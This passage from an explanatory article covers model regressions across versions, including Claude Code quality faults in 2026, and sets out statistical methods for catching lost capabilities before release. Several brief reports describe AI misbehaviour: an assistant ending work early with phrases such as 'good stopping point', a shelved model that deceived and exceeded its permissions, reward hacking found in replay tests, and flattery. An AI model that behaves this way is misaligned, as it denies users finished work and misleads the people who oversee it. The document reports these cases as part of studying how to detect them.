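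Before releasing such changes, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and tried the changes on a small group of users. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. For example, a coding assistant that writes a syntax error may use the error message to fix it and still pass the test, even though the extra step would make a user wait longer. Anthropic also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

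Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and fixed or reversed the changes during September. It was still revising its diagnosis on 12 September, when it added the older Claude Opus 3 to the affected models in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Ten minutes later, it announced that it had measures in place against every fault it had found.

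Anthropic added an automatic check for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method with an exact one. It also developed tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. A test on a separate, correctly configured server could not have found the routing error, because its requests would not have passed through the faulty router.

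OpenAI also had a routing fault when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. ChatGPT had begun choosing automatically between a fast model and one that reasoned at length. The next day, Sam Altman said this switch had been broken for part of launch day, making GPT-5 seem much less capable. Someone who compared GPT-5 with an older reasoning model on launch day may have been testing the fast model without knowing it.

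### Three changes to Claude Code

In early 2026, users again complained that Claude was getting worse, this time mainly in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product, none of which altered the model's weights. Software that used Claude directly through Anthropic's API was unaffected.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Purpose | Checks before release | How Anthropic found the problem |
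|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Slightly lower quality, much shorter waits | Users' complaints |
| Old reasoning deleted after a break | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper, faster return to idle sessions | No fault found by code reviews, automated tests or staff use | Users' complaints, then more than a week of searching |
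| Word limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Shorter output | No regression found in weeks of testing | Removing lines of the prompt one at a time and retesting |

Anthropic's tests did detect a small loss of quality from the first change, which the company accepted because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. It told users about the new default and later made the setting easier to find, but most users left it at medium. The product seemed less intelligent to them, and after more complaints Anthropic reversed the change.

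The second change contained a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can later refer to why it edited a file. The engineers meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but the program kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model could then repeat work or make odd choices because it no longer had access to the reasoning behind its earlier steps.

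This is an edge case in the service, since a test that runs without an hour's pause would never trigger it. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the error harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most of the sessions staff ran, even when they tested the public version. Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the error when it had access to all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. But one known error is a weak test of a reviewer, and Anthropic doesn't report how often Opus 4.7 would flag sound code.

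Anthropic made the third change on the day it released Opus 4.7. The new model wrote more than its predecessor, which made it better at hard problems but more expensive to run. To shorten its output, Anthropic told it to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed a longer one. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, and scores on one of them fell 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

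Anthropic does not explain why the limits reduced coding quality. The model may have stopped writing out steps that helped it, as GPT-4 did in June 2023. Anthropic says, however, that the limits reduced quality in combination with other changes to the prompt, which again suggests that testing changes separately can miss their combined effects.

For those four days, anyone who switched to Opus 4.7 in Claude Code got a new model and a new system prompt at the same time. A user who saw it fail a task that Opus 4.6 had solved the week before could easily have blamed the model.

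The three changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline. On 6 April, while the first two were in effect, programmers arguing about Claude Code on a forum pointed out that Marginlab's daily tracker showed nothing wrong. The tracker could not have triggered the deletion error if its tasks run without long pauses, and the drop in performance from lower effort may have been too small for it to detect.

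Other measurements are hard to connect to these faults. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites tests by Veracode, a software security company, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These differences of one or two points suggest that little had changed, although Nolan presents them as a sign of declining code. Opus 4.1 also wasn't the model that Opus 4.7 replaced. OpenAI's models introduced vulnerabilities in about 30% of tasks, but that large gap is between companies and isn't a regression.

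Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, reported a much larger decline of 47% in Claude's code quality. His team's measure combined defects, security problems and the share of tasks completed. Without separate figures for each, it is unclear how many tasks had stopped working and how many still worked but with more flaws.

Anthropic responded by having more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and removes lines one at a time to see what each does. It gives changes that might reduce quality a longer trial and releases them gradually. The company had already promised better monitoring after the faults of 2025, but users were again the first to notice the new ones. Continuous tests of the API would not have helped much this time, because the faults were in Claude Code.

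### The complaint from AMD

The most detailed complaint about Claude Code came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. She wrote that Claude "has regressed to the point it cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering" (PC Gamer, *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*). She also said that every senior engineer on her team had had similar experiences (TechRadar, *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*).

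She supported the complaint with an analysis of saved Claude Code sessions. A version of that analysis appears in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted under the account benvanik (2026), with a note that Claude produced it from benvanik's data. It covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April 2026.

The clearest change was in how the assistant prepared its edits. The last row of the table is calculated from the published counts and percentages.

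| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file it had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool uses | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Total edits | about 1,160 | about 14,400 | about 14,900 |

An assistant that edits a file without reading it can break nearby code or duplicate existing code, so these figures describe a real change in how it worked for these users. But they come from ordinary use, which also changed. benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. Requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. Running more sessions at once leaves less time to guide each one, and the code may also have become harder to work with as it grew.

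The starting point is also uncertain, because it is based on less than a tenth as many edits as either later period and most of the January logs no longer existed. The assistant read 21.8 files per edit in the last days of January and 6.3 in the following week. This was the largest weekly drop, and it happened within the period that the analysis treats as good.

Some of the other evidence is weak. The users had written a *stop hook*, a program that detected phrases such as "good stopping point" and told the assistant to keep working. It fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the users had added each phrase after seeing the assistant use it to avoid work, so the list was based on the bad period. The published counts are also inconsistent, since they add up to 149 by type of phrase and 176 by date.

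In the analysis, benvanik blames shorter reasoning. From early March, Claude Code increasingly hid the text of the model's reasoning, so benvanik estimated its length from the length of a coded signature attached to each block. Where the text was available, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971. By this estimate, the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late in the month and 560 in the first days of March. It was about 600 after the reasoning was fully hidden.

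Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, replied in *Issue*, a forum thread about the complaint. He said that hiding the reasoning changed only what users saw. The estimates support this, since most of the shortening came before the reasoning was hidden and its length changed little afterwards. Cherny named two other changes that could have shortened the reasoning. Claude Code switched to *adaptive thinking*, in which the model decides how long to reason, when Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February, and it lowered the default effort in early March.

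The February change fits the timing of these logs better than the three changes in Anthropic's later report. The earliest of those three began on 4 March, and by the first week of March the assistant was already reading only 2.5 files per edit. The deletion error overlapped with only the last week of the logs, and the word limits came after the logs ended. Anthropic's report may therefore explain many other users' complaints but not most of the decline that AMD's engineers measured.

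Adaptive thinking may not explain the decline. In the same thread, a user called noxa, who claimed to have written the analysis, said that the decline had occurred with adaptive thinking off and effort at its maximum. noxa believed that Anthropic was rationing reasoning on subscription plans when its servers were busy. The analysis gives this only mixed support, since after 8 March estimated reasoning was 18% *shorter* outside working hours than during them. Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models.

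Another possible cause is a difference between the model versions. Several people in the thread preferred Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, including one who used the models through Amazon's service instead of Claude Code. If Opus 4.6 was more inclined to act before asking questions or reading, some users may have seen a regression in the model itself. Rerunning saved tasks from January with both versions, on the same code and at the same effort level, would have tested this.

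Cherny, posting as bcherny, found more specific evidence in five transcripts of another user's sessions, all with effort set to high. He reported that the model had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off. One user then reported a great improvement, but another still got poor results. Five transcripts are too few to establish a cause, but the pattern resembles other cases in which a model skipped reasoning it needed on a question that looked easy. Anthropic did not discuss adaptive thinking in its later report.

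Anthropic's public explanation also shifted over these weeks. Nolan reports that executives first attributed the problems to changes that the company had announced in its list of updates and had made to reduce waiting and token use. The company did not describe all three changes as mistakes until 23 April. By then, some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and many suspected that the company was short of computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its systems but said the faults had specific technical causes.

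### Losses that developers accepted, and a release they stopped

Developers sometimes know that a new version is worse at something, or attribute the loss to their own priorities. In January 2026, when asked about the quality of GPT-5.2's writing, Altman said that OpenAI had "screwed that up" and that the company had concentrated on reasoning and coding. Training experiments show that concentrating on some skills can weaken others. But Altman was describing where OpenAI had put its effort, so the writing may have suffered from neglect rather than from the training on reasoning and coding. His remark also doesn't show whether tests had found the weakness before launch.

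When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it disclosed that the model tends to give long answers and that this helps on hard problems. For a customer who pays by the token and has only easy tasks, the new version could be worse value than the old one, even if it answers everything correctly. Anthropic then tried to shorten the answers with word limits, which caused a loss it had not expected.

OpenAI's tests led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, before a public release planned for October. The reported problems were deception and exceeding the model's permissions, not the simple errors that a question-and-answer test counts. These problems are serious whether or not they were new, but they are a regression only if GPT-6 Astra behaved better on the same tests.

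### Cases that never become public

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts how often release tests succeed. Developers usually have no reason to announce that tests rejected a candidate model early, so most successes go unpublished. A loss that both tests and users overlook leads to no complaint or investigation. The published cases are mainly those in which tests failed and the damage was obvious enough for many people to object.

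Users are more likely to report a regression that is easy to see. A Thai word in an English answer is hard to miss, and people recognised GPT-4o's flattery within days. A wrong date in a summary, or a wrong answer to a rare medical question that the old version got right, could go unnoticed for months. Even the deletion error in Claude Code, which made the assistant visibly forgetful, lasted 15 days while experienced programmers were using it.

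Developers also decide how much to explain. Anthropic says it doesn't usually publish as much technical detail as it did about the 2025 faults. OpenAI did not announce the April update to GPT-4o in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had included too little information in its release notes. For big launches, OpenAI describes its safety testing in public documents called *system cards*, but the GPT-4o update was one of several smaller revisions to an existing model.

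A company may also prefer some explanations to others, because a bug it has already fixed is less damaging to admit than a shortage of computers or a model that is worse than its predecessor. Anthropic's explanations may still be true, and the dates, software versions and causes it gives are specific enough that errors would be embarrassing. But outsiders can't rerun the requests of March 2026 on that month's servers and settings, so they can check the explanations only against results they saved at the time.

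## How to test for lost cases before release

A developer who still has the old version can compare it with the new one before any customer does. The work has five steps:

1. Collect test cases: past failures, a random sample of real requests, and generated examples of rare inputs.
2. Run both versions on every case several times, under identical settings.
3. Compare the results item by item, over the whole test and within each slice.
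4. Read the negative flips and rerun them, to separate real losses from chance.
5. Block the release, repair the loss, route some requests elsewhere or document the problem, then release the new version in stages.

### Collecting the cases

Past failures are the easiest test cases to collect. After repairing a fault that users reported, a developer can add the prompts that exposed it to the *regression suite*, a fixed set of cases that the old version handles, and rerun the suite on each candidate version. But a regression suite mostly finds faults like those someone has already noticed. A random sample of real requests covers what users currently send, including uses nobody at the company thought of.

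Random samples miss rare cases unless they are very large. If a type of request occurs once in 10,000, the chance that a sample of *n* requests contains none is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, so a developer needs about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one. One example isn't enough to show whether the new version fails reliably on that type of request. A 95% chance of including at least six requires about 105,000 requests, and someone has to grade the answers.

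Generating the rare cases takes much less work. A developer worried about dates in unusual formats can write a hundred of them in an afternoon. But people generate only the cases they think of, and their examples may be tidier than what customers type.

### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested candidate models at OpenAI on real requests. They took ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a candidate model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about using a tool. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

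The researchers compared replay with a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They used each method to predict whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. In the 13 comparisons where the rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%). The prompts from past failures did so 7 times (54%), hardly better than chance.

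Replay predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what its developers wanted. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most large errors came from differences between the test environment and the live service, such as tools that behaved differently. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Replay can still reveal that a problem exists. According to the paper, reading the replayed conversations would have exposed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1.

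These graders looked for misbehaviour, not wrong answers. A developer could adapt the method to find negative flips, because OpenAI says each replayed conversation already has the older model's reply to compare with the new one. But grading is harder without an answer key. The study also left out conversations with attached files and all traffic from business accounts, the API and Codex, so it would have missed losses that affected only companies with their own software and prompts.

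Outside researchers rarely have access to such conversations because, according to OpenAI, developers usually cannot share them. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Predictions based on it were weaker but still informative.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

A test can contain information about rare failures even if none occurs in it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. If *p*(*n*) is that probability for the worst of *n* prompts, they found that it often follows

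−log *p*(*n*) ≈ *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are constants that they estimated from the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing a bad answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The negative natural logarithm of that chance falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 has about a 4.6% chance of producing a bad answer, and the worst in 100,000 has about a 13% chance. The developer could estimate this without running 100,000 prompts.

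When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, since with a forecast of 1% the true value could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were this close, and 34% were too low, which is the more dangerous error.

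Jones and colleagues forecast dangerous instructions and choices such as seeking power, not the loss of answers that an older model got right. A developer could make the same kind of forecast for the old and new versions and compare the results, but would have to name the type of failure in advance. Jones and colleagues also did not test what happens when users start sending different kinds of prompts. If the test prompts include no dates in unusual formats, the forecast probabilities don't show how the model handles such dates.

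*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports accurate forecasts for unseen prompts. The study used 309 harmful requests, each worded 25 ways, with 30% of the prompts for estimation and 70% for checking. If the study split the prompts by individual wording, as the description suggests, most of the "unseen" prompts were rewordings of requests the researchers had already measured. Forecasting failures on a new kind of request would be harder.

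### Running both versions

Testers need to run both versions with the same system prompt, reasoning effort, token limit and sampling settings to find out what the new weights changed. A second comparison should use the settings customers will have, because a token limit that suited the old version may cut off the new one before it answers.

One run per case is too few, because single answers missed many of the changes that Cacioli found with the Reliable Change Index. Cacioli estimated that three runs per question would give the test as a whole a reliability of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, but judging any one question takes many more runs. If the old version succeeds in 9 of 10 runs and the new version in 6 of 10, an exact test shows that two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 30% of the time. With 27 successes in 30 runs against 18 in 30, the chance falls to about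 1.5%.

Running every case 30 times would be expensive, so a developer can run each case three times and then run only those that seem lost another 30 times. The final judgement should use only the later runs, because the developer picked these cases for their poor early results, and some of them will do better next time through regression toward the mean.

Even a model that always chooses its most probable token can give different results when run twice. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with the same command, and 1.3% of its results flipped. With different chips or serving software, up to 2.8% flipped. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which is enough to change a close choice between two tokens. Comparing two runs of the old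 version gives a baseline for these harmless flips.

### Comparing the results item by item

McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, shows whether a difference in accuracy is larger than chance would explain. It ignores the items that both versions got right or both got wrong. If the versions are equally accurate, each remaining item is as likely to be a negative flip as a positive one. With *b* negative flips and *c* positive flips, the statistic is

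(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

and equally accurate versions would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

The invented test of 1,000 prompts had 120 negative and 170 positive flips. If both kinds were equally likely, the 290 flips would split into about 145 each way, with a standard deviation of 8.5. The test statistic is 50² / 290, or about 8.6, and the probability of a value at least this large by chance (the *p-value*) is about 0.003. The average gain is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although the update lost 120 cases. Some of those losses may be bad luck, and only reruns can identify which.

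The same gain is more convincing when the two versions agree on more prompts. If some prompts are hard for both, an update from 80% to 85% might have only 58 negative flips and 108 positive ones, which raises the statistic to about 15. A developer who compares only the two averages cannot tell which of these situations applies.

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon used a version of the test that looks only for declines. They applied it to *quantized* models, which store or process numbers with fewer bits to save money. The test detected an accuracy drop of only 0.3 percentage points in one setup of Llama 3.3 70B, using about 20,000 questions. It also flagged a 39-point drop in another setup. The researchers suspect a bug in that setup's serving software, because the same quantized model lost much less accuracy with other software.

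However, a model can pass this test after losing many correct answers. One 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B had almost exactly the original's average accuracy, but 8.7% of its results flipped between right and wrong. About half of these flips were losses, roughly 1,100 of the 25,282 questions, compared with about 160 losses when the researchers reran the original. Kübler and colleagues treat this copy as sound, which is reasonable if average accuracy is what matters, but a customer who relied on some of the lost answers would now get wrong ones.

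For the same reason, one of their suggestions suits compressed copies better than new versions. To save time, they ran the original model ten times with some randomness and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved MMLU-Pro while keeping 86% to 89% of the flips from two compressed setups. But it also removes the questions on which a new version's repeated failure would most clearly be a regression, those the old version always answered correctly. Cacioli's comparison of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 showed that updates can cause large losses.

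### Checking slices without too many false alarms

Small slices have few flips, so the formula above is inaccurate for them and an exact calculation is better. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which uses McNemar's test to compare detectors of AI-written text, switches to the exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 flips.

Suppose the old version answers 38 of 40 prompts about unusual dates correctly. The new version loses six of these and gains one, so it answers 33 correctly. If gains and losses were equally likely, the seven changed answers would have 2⁷ = 128 equally likely patterns. Eight of these have at most one gain, and another eight have at most one loss, so the two-sided p-value is 16/128, or 0.125. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, uses this two-sided test. Testing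 only for declines, as Kübler and colleagues do, would halve the p-value to 0.0625, still above the usual limit of 0.05.

So accuracy on the slice could fall from 95% to 82.5% without the difference being statistically significant, even if the new model is worse on these cases. If the developer doubled the slice to 80 prompts and found 12 losses and 2 gains, the p-value would be 0.013. The added prompts need to be substantially different, though. Forty variations on one sentence may all depend on the same rule, in which case six failures are closer to one failure counted six times.

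Testing many slices produces false alarms. A developer who tests 200 slices at the 5% level should expect about 10 even if nothing changed. Very small slices produce fewer because the exact test is conservative when there are few flips. With seven flips, for example, only a split of seven to none is significant, and this happens by chance 1.6% of the time.

One remedy is to divide the 5% limit by the number of slices, 200, giving 0.00025. This would leave few false alarms, but a slice with no gains would need at least 13 losses to be flagged, nearly a third of a 40-item slice. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 5% times its rank divided by 200. It then flags every slice up to that point as changed. If ten slices each had ten losses and no gains, their p-values would all be about 0.002.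 The limit for the tenth-ranked value is 0.0025, so the procedure would flag all ten, while the stricter rule would flag none of them. On average, at most about 5% of the slices that the procedure flags should be false alarms.

A developer can also write new cases for each slice that raises an alarm and test the slice again. At the 5% level, about one in twenty false alarms would recur in the second test.

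Testing each benchmark separately can reveal losses that barely change the average. Kübler and colleagues found that a compressed copy of Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.11 points overall across six benchmarks (p = 0.21). When they tested the largest drop on any one benchmark, correcting for having picked the largest, the p-value was 0.014. The damage may have been concentrated in one kind of question, but they tested many copies, so this result could also be a false alarm.

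### Reading the flips

Someone has to read the negative flips to find out what caused each one. Some may come from a wrong answer key, an answer cut off by the token limit, or correct code inside formatting marks that the grader could not handle. Each of these needs a different fix, and retraining the model would be the wrong response to most of them.

When thousands of answers have changed, another model can help to describe the differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this. The researchers gave two models the same 1,000 WildChat prompts, and a third model listed the differences between each pair of answers. They grouped similar differences, had a model summarise each group, and checked the summaries on 500 other prompts. They also compared this method with one that uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool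 that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret.

Both methods found undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. People might welcome the tables, but software built for plain text could fail on them.

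Both methods missed a change that the researchers already knew about. The test used a Gemma model from an earlier study, trained to assume that its user was a woman. Few of the WildChat prompts were likely to bring out this assumption, and it rarely showed even on those. The methods instead reported that the model's answers were shorter and less detailed, which was true but a side effect of the training.

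*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) added a stricter check against false alarms. One model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a description of how the two versions differ. Another model uses that description to guess which version wrote a new answer. The researchers keep a description only if it helps the second model tell the versions apart, and they apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the results. Each description costs about nine cents to produce and check.

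To test the method, the researchers instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas. The method identified the persona in every run, even though the prompts were about other traits. It also found side effects of real changes. After the researchers edited ten facts directly in a Llama model's weights, the model kept drifting to subjects connected to those facts, such as Albania and the Soviet Union. A fixed test with yes-or-no answers showed almost no change.

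The method's findings depend heavily on the prompts. Pope and colleagues also examined a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, they found no reliable difference from the original. On prompts to complete factual sentences, the changed model more often left blanks or made false statements. Pope and colleagues warn that their method may miss rare failures because it compares typical answers. Its descriptions are more useful for choosing new slices to test than for certifying that nothing was lost.

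### Blocking, repairing or documenting a loss

It helps to write down the standards for release before testing, because a team that chooses them after seeing the results may find reasons to accept almost any loss. For example, a medical company could refuse to release any version that reliably fails a case where a wrong answer might injure a patient, but tolerate losing a few trivia questions.

Changing the training or the system prompt to repair a loss produces a new candidate, which may fail other cases that the old version handled. The developer therefore needs to repeat the full comparison, not just retest the cases that prompted the repair. If a loss isn't worth repairing, the developer can tell customers which kinds of request got worse and keep the old version available to those who rely on it for such requests.

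### Sending risky requests to the old version

Routing avoids retraining, but the service has to recognise which requests the new version will fail. This is easy if those requests share an obvious feature, such as a particular file format. Sheng and Lu tested whether measurements of the models could identify those requests when they don't.

The study covered six updates of openly available models. Five were between fairly similar versions: Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 and Gemma 1.1 to 2. The sixth, Llama 2 to 3, was a much larger jump and was analysed separately. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro and GPQA for multiple-choice questions, GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP for programming.

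The simplest idea is that an update loses the answers the old model was least sure of. Sheng and Lu tested this with *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen lost answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen retained one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect signal gives 1. The table covers the five similar updates.

| Benchmark | Old successes lost | AUROC of the old model's low confidence | Signal that helped most often |
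|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 25–29% | 0.74–0.84 | New model's confidence |
| GPQA | 29–47% | 0.65–0.75 | New model's confidence |
| GSM8K | 3–24% | 0.54–0.68 | New model's confidence |
| MATH | 5–55% | 0.55–0.70 | Difference between the models' probabilities |
| HumanEval | 10–25% | 0.44–0.64 | Difference between the models' probabilities |
| MBPP | 10–14% | 0.48–0.70 | Difference between the models' probabilities |

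The Mistral update raised accuracy on MATH by 1.8 percentage points, but the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems (55%) that the old version had solved.

On multiple-choice questions, the old model's low confidence in a correct answer was a fairly good warning that the update would lose it, but on mathematics and code it was often little better than guessing. In the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3, it was worse than guessing on MMLU-Pro (AUROC 0.30), because Llama 2 tended to be more confident in the correct answers that Llama 3 lost than in those it kept.

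Sheng and Lu used the new model's confidence as a baseline and tested whether other signals improved on it. Some signals came from a single model, such as the gap between its two most probable options or how widely its attention spread across the prompt. Others compared the two models, including how much probability each gave to the same answer and how far their internal states differed. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the two models' probabilities helped most often, perhaps because a program can look fluent and still contain a mistake. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

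On multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro that the old model had answered correctly, the difference between the two models' option probabilities identified lost answers with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00. But this is close to checking whether the answer changed, and any change to a correct answer is a loss. Operators of a live service don't know which old answers were right. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the AUROC of this signal fell to 0.67–0.77, and the AUROC of the new model's confidence fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63. Low confidence also marks questions that neither model can answer, and sending those to the old model doesn't help.

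They then simulated a service that sends the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. The table shows three cases they discuss, each using a signal that compares the models. The answer counts are calculated from their percentages.

| Update and test | Negative flips repaired | Correct new answers lost | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 12 of 45 | about 16 | −0.3 |
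| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 8 of 26 | 8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 5 of 17 | 2 | +1.8 |

Sheng and Lu report a clear net gain only in the Gemma case, and the evidence for it is weak. The gain of 1.8 points is three of HumanEval's 164 problems, and McNemar's test on the five gains and two losses gives a p-value of 0.45. They also chose the signals after seeing the results, and they say that a real service would need separate data to set them up. The new model's confidence would have caught 18 of the 45 lost answers in the Qwen case, more than the signal in the table, but none in the Gemma case.

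The signals also require access to a model's internal probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. In the Gemma case, the old model must also write a full answer to every request so that the new model can score it. The company would therefore pay to run both models even on the 90% of requests it doesn't send back.

### Releasing in stages

In a *staged release*, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users and increases that share only if no serious problem appears. The old version keeps running, so the developer can switch back quickly. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o, and with a staged release most users would have stayed on the old version.

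The small first stage limits harm, but the developer sees few rare cases in it. If a service gets a million requests a day, a 1% stage receives 10,000 of them, so a case that occurs once in 10,000 requests will appear about once a day on average. The developer would need about three days to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A stage that lasts a few hours mainly tests for crashes and very common faults.

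Comparing groups of users is less sensitive than comparing answers to the same prompts. Each request normally goes to only one version, so McNemar's test does not apply. If the failure rate rises from 2% to 3%, the developer needs about 3,800 graded requests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the rise affects only a slice that makes up 1% of traffic, each group needs about 380,000 requests to include that many from the slice.

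The developer can compare the two versions on the same requests by sending some requests to both and showing the user only one answer. This works for questions but is risky for assistants that act, since both versions could send the same email. After launch, the developer can repeat its pre-release measurements, as Williams and colleagues did, to find out which forecasts were wrong.

### How a regression suite wears out

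The regression suite grows with each release, but its old cases become less informative as developers train models to pass them. Suppose a company saves 50 questions about unusual dates to represent the thousands of formats that its customers use. A new version fails some of them, so the team adds these questions, or close copies, to the training data. The next version passes all 50. It may have learned to read dates, or it may have learned only the 50 answers, and the team can't tell which from the suite. The Llama model that Nezhurina and colleagues trained on their problem about Alice's brothers and sisters is an example of learning only the answers.

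A test suite can become less useful even if nobody trains on it. If a team makes 20 candidate versions and keeps the one that passes the most saved cases, it partly selects for luck on those cases. The saved prompts also gradually stop resembling what customers send as their habits change.

Williams and colleagues found that prompts from past failures performed poorly, which fits this pattern, but they did not test whether training was the reason. Prompts that a team selects because an earlier model failed on them are already unusual, and this alone could make them a poor guide to ordinary use.

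Passing a saved test case means less each time developers train the model toward it. Developers can slow this decline by keeping some cases from the people who train the model, and by writing new versions of the others for each release, with different names, numbers and wording. They can then compare pass rates on the saved and new cases. If a model passes 98% of the saved date questions and 80% of the new ones, the saved questions overstate its ability by 18 points. The old cases are still worth running, because a failure on one shows that the model has lost a case its predecessor handled.
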